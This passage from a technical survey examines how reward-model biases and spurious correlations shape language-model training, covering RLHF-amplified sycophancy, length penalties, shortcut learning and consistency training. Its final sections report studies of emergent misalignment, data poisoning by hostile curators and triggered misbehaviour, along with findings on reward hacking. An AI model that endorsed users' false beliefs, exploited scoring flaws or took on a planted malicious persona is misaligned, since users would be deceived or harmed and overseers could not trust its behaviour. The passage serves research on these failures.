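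Combining the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness also worked: the preference for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%, and the preference for length fell to 45.2%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a language model using the repaired reward models, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

### When optimisation increases sycophancy

A biased reward doesn't always make the trained model worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for one behaviour, endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. At the optimum, the average of $A$ changes by

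$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(A,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

This follows from writing the new average as $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A\,e^{r/\beta}]\,/\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]$ and subtracting the old one. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when endorsement and $e^{r/\beta}$ are positively correlated among the starting model's own answers. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among endorsing answers and $m_0$ is the average among the others.

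When $\beta$ is large, the kind of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common, but when $\beta$ is small, the few highest-scoring answers dominate the exponential and can reverse this effect. Suppose that every correcting answer has a reward of 1, while endorsing answers have a reward of 0 nine times out of ten and 2 otherwise. If the starting model endorses the belief half the time, endorsement falls to 38% with $\beta = 1$ but rises to 85% with $\beta = 0.25$, because the exponential then gives most of the weight to the rare endorsing answers with a reward of 2. A developer who compared only average rewards would have predicted a fall in both cases.

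Shapira and colleagues add that a starting model confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune, because it produces almost no endorsing answers for training to amplify. This holds when optimisation is weak, but the list example shows that strong optimisation can raise a behaviour from 1% to 60%.

They then trace the reward gap back to the annotators. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can separate the two kinds. For each such pair, take the log-odds that people choose the endorsing answer, and average them:

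$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ endorses the belief and $y_0$ corrects it. Under three assumptions, $B(x)$ equals the gap in average reward: the comparisons are unlimited, the reward model can represent any scores, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If the choices only roughly follow the formula, a positive gap is still guaranteed when $B(x)$ is large enough compared with the error.

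People can choose the endorsing answer in most comparisons without $B(x)$ being positive. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth. They then choose it in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it is about −0.09, so the reward model gives correcting answers the higher average score.

People may choose answers that endorse a false belief in the prompt because those answers sound supportive, or because they hold the belief themselves. The second is most likely when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using separate judges would reduce sycophancy, but they haven't tested this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could also shift many annotators' choices in the same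 direction, though they have no data yet. If they are right, collecting more labels would not average the bias away.

To see how common the reward gap is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Corrections averaged higher on the rest, so weak optimisation should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

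They tested this with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsement had the higher average score and fell on the others. The gaps in average score came from a different model's answers, so they carried over between models. One model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its SFT version.

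Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty divides $m_1$ by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$, so the smallest one that stops sycophancy from rising is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.25$, a penalty $\lambda$ of about 0.43 brings endorsement back from 85% to 50%. Of all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the resulting model is the closest in KL divergence to the one that training would have produced without the penalty. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs.

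They did not test the correction, although earlier work they cite reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal. The method requires a detector that can distinguish endorsement from neutrality, and training against an imperfect detector could teach the model to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses.

### Shorter answers, new faults

Correcting a reward for one feature can also change others. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO and a length penalty. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and each setting was run four times. The trained models then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open factual questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, they also had to state how confident they were.

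| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4, so calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) grew, mostly because of the lower accuracy. Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused these changes. The exact size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy under the largest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

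The paper's explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already score hedged answers lower. *One Bias After Another* supports the second claim. All five reward models it tested, including the one in this experiment, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. However, the length experiment didn't measure whether the reward for confidence caused the change, and less hedging alone wouldn't explain why the model got more facts wrong.

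The experiment also shows that real training can be far from the theoretical optimum. With $\beta = 0.02$, a penalty of 8 per 100 tokens would divide an answer's probability by about 55 for each extra token, ignoring any reward the token earned. But answers became only 17% shorter in 600 training steps. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

Length and sycophancy can also be linked. Eight models wrote 14,375 answers to people who had described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users judged to be at fault. After adjusting for model and prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement, but in the training experiment it did not significantly change how often models abandoned an answer when challenged.

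### What a fixed set of answers cannot show

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, for instance by testing whether its scores still correlate with answer length. The theory in *Reward Bias Substitution* explains why a reward model can pass such a check and still produce a worse language model.

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and that each has a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model. The repair removes a weight of 0.1 on length, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the three are normally distributed, the repair changes the trained model's average confidence by minus the correlation between confidence and length in the starting model, and its average quality by minus the correlation between quality and length. The same repair can therefore raise or lower confidence and raise or lower quality, depending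 on the signs of the two correlations, which gives four possible combinations.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Better answers, new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

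The reward model is the same in every row, before and after the repair, so any score calculated from one fixed set of answers is also the same, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. The paper's impossibility theorem generalizes this result by showing that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish the four outcomes.

The theorem covers single prompts and answers, and assumes that training reaches the optimum $\pi^*$. Rewards and features must be bounded, so the proof cuts off the normal distributions far from the centre. No feature may duplicate the others, and each must be able to vary while the rest stay fixed. These conditions are mild, except for the assumption that training reaches the optimum.

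The theorem shows only that fixed tests fail in some cases, so they can still be informative. The paper cites an experiment in which reward models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-N selection and 0.61 with their performance in reinforcement learning.

The four cases also differ only in the starting model. If the test answers come from the starting model itself, the importance-sampling identity can in principle be used to predict the trained model's behaviour by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. But the effective sample size can be very small. For $n$ answers with normally distributed rewards of standard deviation $s$, it is about $n\,e^{-s^2/\beta^2}$. With $s = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, 10,000 answers would give an effective sample size of about one.

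A more practical approach is to use the repaired reward model and examine the resulting answers. A companion theorem states that one can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring true quality and every listed spurious feature in the trained model's answers, with and without the repair. This is almost true by definition, since the paper defines the outcomes by those measurements. The paper also defines redirection broadly, counting any change in another spurious feature, even a reduction in overconfidence. The paper recommends testing at least two different starting models, with best-of-N selection or a short training run, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

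Of 30 papers on repairing such biases, none reports enough to show that a repair removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of the five comes from new tests in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Of the other 25, 12 reported better answers after optimisation but did not track the other features, and 13 did not measure the quality of the resulting answers. Some of the repairs in these 25 papers may still have worked well.

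### What repairs achieve

The new tests compared two ways of removing a length bias from five reward models. One estimates the average score for answers of each length and subtracts it. The other comes from *One Bias After Another* and changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$. It averages $\mathbf{h}$ over long correct answers and over concise ones, takes the difference, and scales it to a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1. It then removes that direction from every answer before scoring:

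$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

On AlpacaEval prompts, the score adjustment reduced the average size of the correlation it targets, between length and reward across all answers to all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three reward models that had mildly favoured long answers now favoured short ones.

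Adjusting the reward models had a small and mixed effect on the selected answers. In length-controlled comparisons, answers selected by the adjusted models won between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time against those selected by the unadjusted models. On school mathematics, the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Removing the internal direction worked better. On AlpacaEval, it brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models, and the selected answers won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four of them. For the fifth, which already slightly favoured short answers, they won only 46.2%. On mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, mostly because of one old reward model. The two papers share three authors, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The tests also did not measure confidence or sycophancy, so the improvements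 could have come with a new bias.

*One Bias After Another* also gives an example of overcorrection in training data. It used a model to expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the answers. An older reward model preferred correct solutions to wrong ones much more often when the correct solutions were expanded. Several newer reward models did the opposite and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the comparisons to remove the preference for length, and seem to have gone too far. Removing the length direction reduced both kinds of error without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions.

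The same method reduced the bias against hedging. Afterwards, the reward models still preferred a direct answer when they had ranked the options correctly, but preferred a hedged one when they had ranked them wrongly. The method also reduced biases towards answers in particular positions. It was much less effective against sycophancy and preferences for the writing style of particular language models, which don't seem to correspond to a single direction.

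All these repairs address features that someone has already identified. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an independent audit that tested the reward model from the length-penalty experiment on 17 other suspected features. The reward model favoured 10 of them that a language model judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

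## What no training objective can recover from the data

Weights, penalties and preference losses can counter a shortcut if the training data contain examples that break it. If a spurious feature accompanies the core feature in every example, changing the objective can't identify which one the model should use. The impossibility theorem for reward repairs is similar because one fixed set of answers is compatible with several outcomes.

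### Two rules with the same loss

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to label restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Every positive review in the training set mentions the restaurant's ambiance, and no negative review does. The model could judge a review by the opinions in it (the core feature) or by whether it mentions ambiance (the spurious one). The argument that training can't choose between these rules has three premises:

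1. The two features occur together in every training example.
2. The model can apply either rule with equal confidence, so both rules give the right label the same probability on every example.
3. The training objective depends on the model only through those probabilities.

If all three hold, the objective has the same value for both rules. Here each rule assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label it predicts, so the loss is 0.01.

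| Review | Ambiance | Label | Loss, opinion rule | Loss, ambiance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great food in a lovely room | Yes | Positive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cosy place, kind staff | Yes | Positive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The soup was cold | No | Negative | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| We waited an hour to order | No | Negative | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With weights $w_1$ to $w_4$, the total loss is $0.01\,(w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4)$ under either rule. Counting the first review a thousand times raises both totals equally. DFT's weights don't help, because they come from probabilities that are the same under both rules. Balancing the groups is impossible because the data contain no negative reviews that mention ambiance and no positive ones that don't.

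More data of the same kind wouldn't help either. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, consider the set of all rules with a low expected loss on the training distribution $p$,

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. Held-out examples from the same distribution can't distinguish between these rules.

Suppose we add a fifth review, "Beautiful room, awful food", labeled "negative". The opinion rule has a loss of 0.01 on it and the ambiance rule a loss of 4.61. If the review has weight $w$, it adds about $4.6w$ more loss to the ambiance rule than to the opinion rule, so any positive weight breaks an exact tie.

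The weight has to be larger if training already favours the ambiance rule. Suppose it does so as strongly as an extra penalty of 23 on the opinion rule would. The weight must then exceed 23/4.6, or about 5. Five different reviews of this kind, each with weight 1, would add just as much to the loss and would probably work better. A model could also learn to follow ambiance except in the one review it has memorised. That rule fits all the data, so no weight on the fifth review separates it from the opinion rule. Memorising five exceptions takes more effort than memorising one. (In a model that fits every example, the effect of weights can fade anyway.)

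### What decides when the data don't

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that two rules fit perfectly. Each of its 200 examples gives two numbers and an answer, such as 3 and 7 with the answer 5. The answer is always both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. For a pair outside the dataset, such as 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

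After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule on 65.3% of such test questions and the second on 34.7%. Nothing in the examples favours either rule, so this split must come from the model and the training process. The first number was written in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, which may have affected the split.

Gao and colleagues then tried to steer the model with a sentence saying which number to use. Their method trains on three versions of every example: the original, one with the correct sentence added, and one with a misleading sentence. Its loss is

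$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_+ - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_-),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$, $\mathcal{L}_+$ and $\mathcal{L}_-$ are the losses on the three versions, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the added terms. The minus sign discourages the model from giving the right answer after the misleading sentence. The test questions contained neither sentence.

| Training | Follows the first number when intended | Follows the second number when intended |
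|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Correct sentence in the prompt | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| Three versions, all with an ordinary loss | 60.0% | 84.2% |
| Three versions, with the minus sign | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The method could select either rule, so the information that decided between them came from the sentences. The model could use that information because it had learned to read before fine-tuning. The original 200 examples still fit both rules equally well.

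Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also put the missing information into words, but they described the shortcut instead of the intended rule. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews scored from 0 to 4, where every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and all others scored lower. During training, the prompt told the model to score reviews that mentioned ambiance higher. At test time, they removed this instruction and reversed the correlation. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the correlation. Prompts about an unrelated concept worked much worse, so the developer has to know what the shortcut is.

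This is probably because a model that follows instructions can fit such data without changing its default behaviour. It could also have learned to use ambiance regardless of the instruction, which would fit the data just as well.

Without such help, training tends to favour the simpler feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that networks trained on artificial tasks learn a simpler spurious feature first. This slows their learning of the core feature, and the spurious feature continues to influence them even after they have learned the core one. Lee and colleagues tested the same bias with pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. When this pairing no longer held, models trained with ordinary training, group DRO or Just Train Twice could tell cars from trucks no better than chance.

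A shortcut can also come from pretraining. *LEVI* (2024) cites a theoretical result that fine-tuning on data without a spurious feature may not remove a model's existing reliance on it. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned on images of birds on plain grey backgrounds may be an example.

### How few counterexamples are enough

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that when pretrained models did well on examples that break a shortcut, they were learning from rare exceptions in the training data, so their success only seems to contradict the argument. They fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where predicting entailment from shared words fails half the time. BERT trained from scratch scored 49.9%, pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and the largest RoBERTa model scored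 77.1%.

MultiNLI has 393,000 training examples. Tu and colleagues counted 727 in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably with a stricter matching rule.) When Tu and colleagues removed enough examples with high word overlap and no entailment, most pretrained models fell to nearly chance accuracy on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples didn't have this effect. The models had therefore learned from a small minority of the data, which is consistent with this section's argument.

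The number of exceptions needed depends on the pattern. In a set of 364,000 question pairs from Quora, pairs with the same words usually mean the same thing, but Tu and colleagues found 247 that don't. In one pair from the matching test set, the first question is whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, and the second is whether all dogs are dumb or some are smart. Pretraining hardly helped on this test set, where RoBERTa scored at most 42.6% and BERT trained from scratch scored 40.6%. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples like those in each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on the question pairs, whose sentences are longer and more complex.

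Longer training also helped. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples levelled off after about three passes over the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when accuracy on ordinary examples levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned from the exceptions.

If the training set contains no exceptions to a spurious correlation, a few labelled exceptions from elsewhere may be enough to identify the intended feature. Lee and colleagues removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the Waterbirds training set. They then trained a network with two outputs, both of which had to label the remaining images correctly. They also used a penalty to make the outputs' predictions as independent as possible on unlabelled images that included the missing combinations, so that one output could come to depend on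 the bird and the other on the background. Finally, they labelled a few images on which the outputs disagreed and kept the output that was right more often.

This gave a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. With four labels, the method beat both ordinary training and last-layer retraining with 128 labelled images from the test distribution. The extra objective used the new images efficiently, but it needed some that showed birds against backgrounds other than their usual ones.

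### Invariance across environments

Invariance objectives use data from several environments, such as different hospitals, websites or periods, to train a model towards a rule that predicts equally well in all of them. They don't require labels for the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the best-known version, invariant risk minimisation, in 2019. It is designed to learn features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

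Suppose the restaurant reviews come from two cities. Reviews that mention ambiance are positive 90% of the time in the first city and 60% of the time in the second, while reviews with favourable opinions are positive 95% of the time in both. Pooling the data hides this difference. An invariance objective penalises the model for relying on ambiance because its association with positive reviews differs between the cities.

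If ambiance matched the label in 90% of reviews in both cities, the objective would have no difference to penalise. If opinions and ambiance each matched the label perfectly in both cities, the two rules would have the same loss everywhere, so splitting the data by city would not help tell them apart. The objective would wrongly penalise the core feature too if reviewers in the second city gave lower scores for the same opinions.

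### What rejected answers add

Training only on accepted answers discards the rejected ones, which are another possible source of counterexamples. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, studied models with about 7 billion parameters that learned from their own solutions to math problems. A filter that checked only the final answer accepted solutions with useless steps. One accepted solution, about saving for a $100 wallet, doubles the price to $200 for no reason and still ends with the right answer.

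When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on more and more of its own correct solutions to a fixed set of problems, its accuracy levelled off and, on one benchmark, fell. To test whether useless steps were the cause, they inserted steps that usually led to wrong answers into solutions that still ended correctly. The model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had written them.

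Rejected solutions can reveal which steps make a model less likely to reach the right answer. Setlur and colleagues estimate the model's success rate before and after each step. If 60% of its attempts succeed from one point and only 20% succeed after the next step, that step has an advantage of −0.4. Their main method cuts a wrong solution off at its most damaging step and trains the model to prefer a correct solution. This improved accuracy as much as using eight times as much SFT data. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones gave no improvement over SFT, because it penalised every step in the wrong solution, including the good ones.

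The method needs accurate estimates of whether each step helps. If a model usually recovers from a useless step on the training problems, the step can look helpful and training will reinforce it. The method also needs a starting model that hasn't memorised its training data. In an artificial path-finding puzzle, it worked from an early checkpoint but did no better than supervised fine-tuning from an over-trained checkpoint, where every step already seemed to lead to success.

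Rejected answers are also only as informative as the filter is accurate. The filter in the worked example favors length as well as correctness, so a model would learn to favor both. Setlur and colleagues' filter did not favor length when assessing the final answer, so a rejection reliably indicated an error.

Giving rejected answers a negative weight creates a different problem. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that the objective then has no upper limit. Lowering a rejected answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% raises the objective as much as lowering it from 100% to 1%, so training can keep pushing the probability down and eventually ruin the model. The importance ratio that the paper applies to bad answers prevents this because it shrinks as the model becomes less likely to write them.

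### SFT, DPO and KTO compared

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared SFT with two methods that also learn from rejected answers. DPO trains on pairs of a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right),$$

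where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) doesn't need pairs. It takes single answers marked good or bad and raises or lowers their probability relative to the starting model, with a push that fades as the change grows.

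The experiment produced 162 trained models by combining three Llama models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), nine datasets, three training methods and two levels of contamination. Contaminated examples had a planted feature, such as a date that appeared in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one. They made up 10% of the data at the lower level and 90% at the higher level. The table gives average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%.

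| Task and planted feature | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions, certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Document questions, a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Document questions, answer late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Document questions, always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
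| Arithmetic, certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Writing with a tiny vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

On the other two datasets, which tested instruction following, accuracy was mostly close to zero.

SFT did better on most of the document questions, and the preference methods did much better on arithmetic. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that learning whole answers helps a model use the document, while comparing answers helps it tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. But these gaps already existed at 10% contamination, so we can learn little about shortcuts from them. SFT also ran for three passes over the data at a higher learning rate, while DPO and KTO ran for one. The preference-trained models may simply have stayed closer to the original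 Llama models, whose scores the paper doesn't report.

The changes between 10% and 90% contamination are more informative. More contamination often had little effect, probably because many of the planted features don't interfere with a correct answer. A model can learn to include a date and still answer the question, so accuracy doesn't measure whether it has learned to add dates. Training questions for the arithmetic problems with small answers could include an extra division to bring the result into range, but solving them still required correct working. The largest drop came where the feature replaced the answer. When 90% of the chosen answers were "no answer", SFT lost 36 points and DPO lost 2.5.

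Even at 90%, a tenth of the examples lacked the planted feature, so the experiment doesn't test the case in which two rules fit the data perfectly.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training makes a model's outputs agree across different samples or versions of a prompt, usually without outside labels. It could remove a fault that appears only sometimes, but a model that always follows ambiance is already consistent, so this training would not correct it.

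Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on models they had fine-tuned to have one of four faults. Five create training labels from the model's own output, for instance by choosing its most confident answer or asking it to revise a draft. The other two, BCT and ACT, use pairs of prompts, one with a cue that triggers the fault and one without. BCT trains the model to give the same output for both prompts, and ACT trains it to have the same internal activations.

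For the shortcut, Africa and Mani used restaurant reviews from the same collection as Wichers and colleagues. They kept positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that didn't, and trained on 2,019 of them. They then measured how often the model followed the pattern on 4,279 reviews that broke it.

| Fault | Runs in which label-creating methods reduced it | Average change with ACT, points | Average change with BCT, points |
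|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Ambiance shortcut | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The label-creating methods had no systematic effect on the ambiance shortcut in 173 runs. BCT reduced it in 14 of 20 runs, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. ACT and BCT greatly reduced other faults, but this may partly reflect general damage to the models. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while those trained with the label-creating methods averaged about 52%.

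The fourth fault also came from data that fit two rules. Users in the training examples proposed solutions to arithmetic problems and were always right, so a model could learn either to check the solution or to agree with it. Consistency training usually made models more likely to agree with wrong answers, but the effect depended on the starting model. Agreement with wrong answers rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base Llama models and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions.

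## Careless and adversarial curation

Training data can fit two rules by accident or by design. A careless curator selects examples for one property without noticing that they share another. A hostile curator selects examples to plant a trait in the model. These examples can all be genuine, so checking them won't expose the curator. An outsider who doesn't control the selection can still corrupt the judgements behind it, for instance by voting dishonestly on a platform that trains on its users' choices, even when the curator is trustworthy.

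### Insecure code and the framing around it

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original rates of misaligned answers were 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

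*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misbehaviour.

Since the insecure answers were the same in both datasets, the flaws alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues argued that a well-meaning assistant would write flawed code for a teacher but would not slip it to a user who wanted working code. A curator who selected flawed code and left out the teaching context would therefore also select for a malicious author. "Write insecure code" and "act maliciously" both fit every example in the resulting dataset, so minimizing the training loss doesn't determine which one the model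 learns.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison of secure and insecure code on four models. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
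| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code did much more damage than fine-tuning on secure code in every model. But secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so narrow fine-tuning of any kind probably caused part of their drop.

The teaching context protects models less broadly than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question was placed inside a note about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching version reached only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the teaching context had therefore confined the misbehaviour to prompts that resembled the training data.

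Nadaf found that the teaching version gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model no protection against misalignment. It produced misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the original version. The first training step on the original version did push the model harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the teaching version, but only by about 7%, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either.

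### Rival explanations

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the model learns many characters in pretraining and that flawed data strengthen the malicious ones. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers did too. Because a reward carries far less information than a written example, this suggests the trait was already in the model and easy to bring out.

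Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. On this account, models learn the character during pretraining, and the fine-tuning data select it.

A competing explanation is that misalignment spreads beyond the narrow task as a side effect of optimisation, because some of the internal directions that help with the task also govern unrelated behaviour. In the main experiment, Nadaf identified a small set of directions associated with reckless speakers before any fine-tuning, then blocked them throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that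 behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had received no safety training.

Costa and Vicente propose that the model also becomes worse at keeping characters apart. They had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The large rise after secure code suggests that much of the increase comes from narrow training itself. Costa and Vicente offer their idea as an addition to the persona account.

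### Why dilution can mislead

A small share of bad examples can affect a model's internal features even when misalignment does not appear. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature for questionable characters was already more active at 5%.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. In another dataset, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model trained on these recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored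 on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

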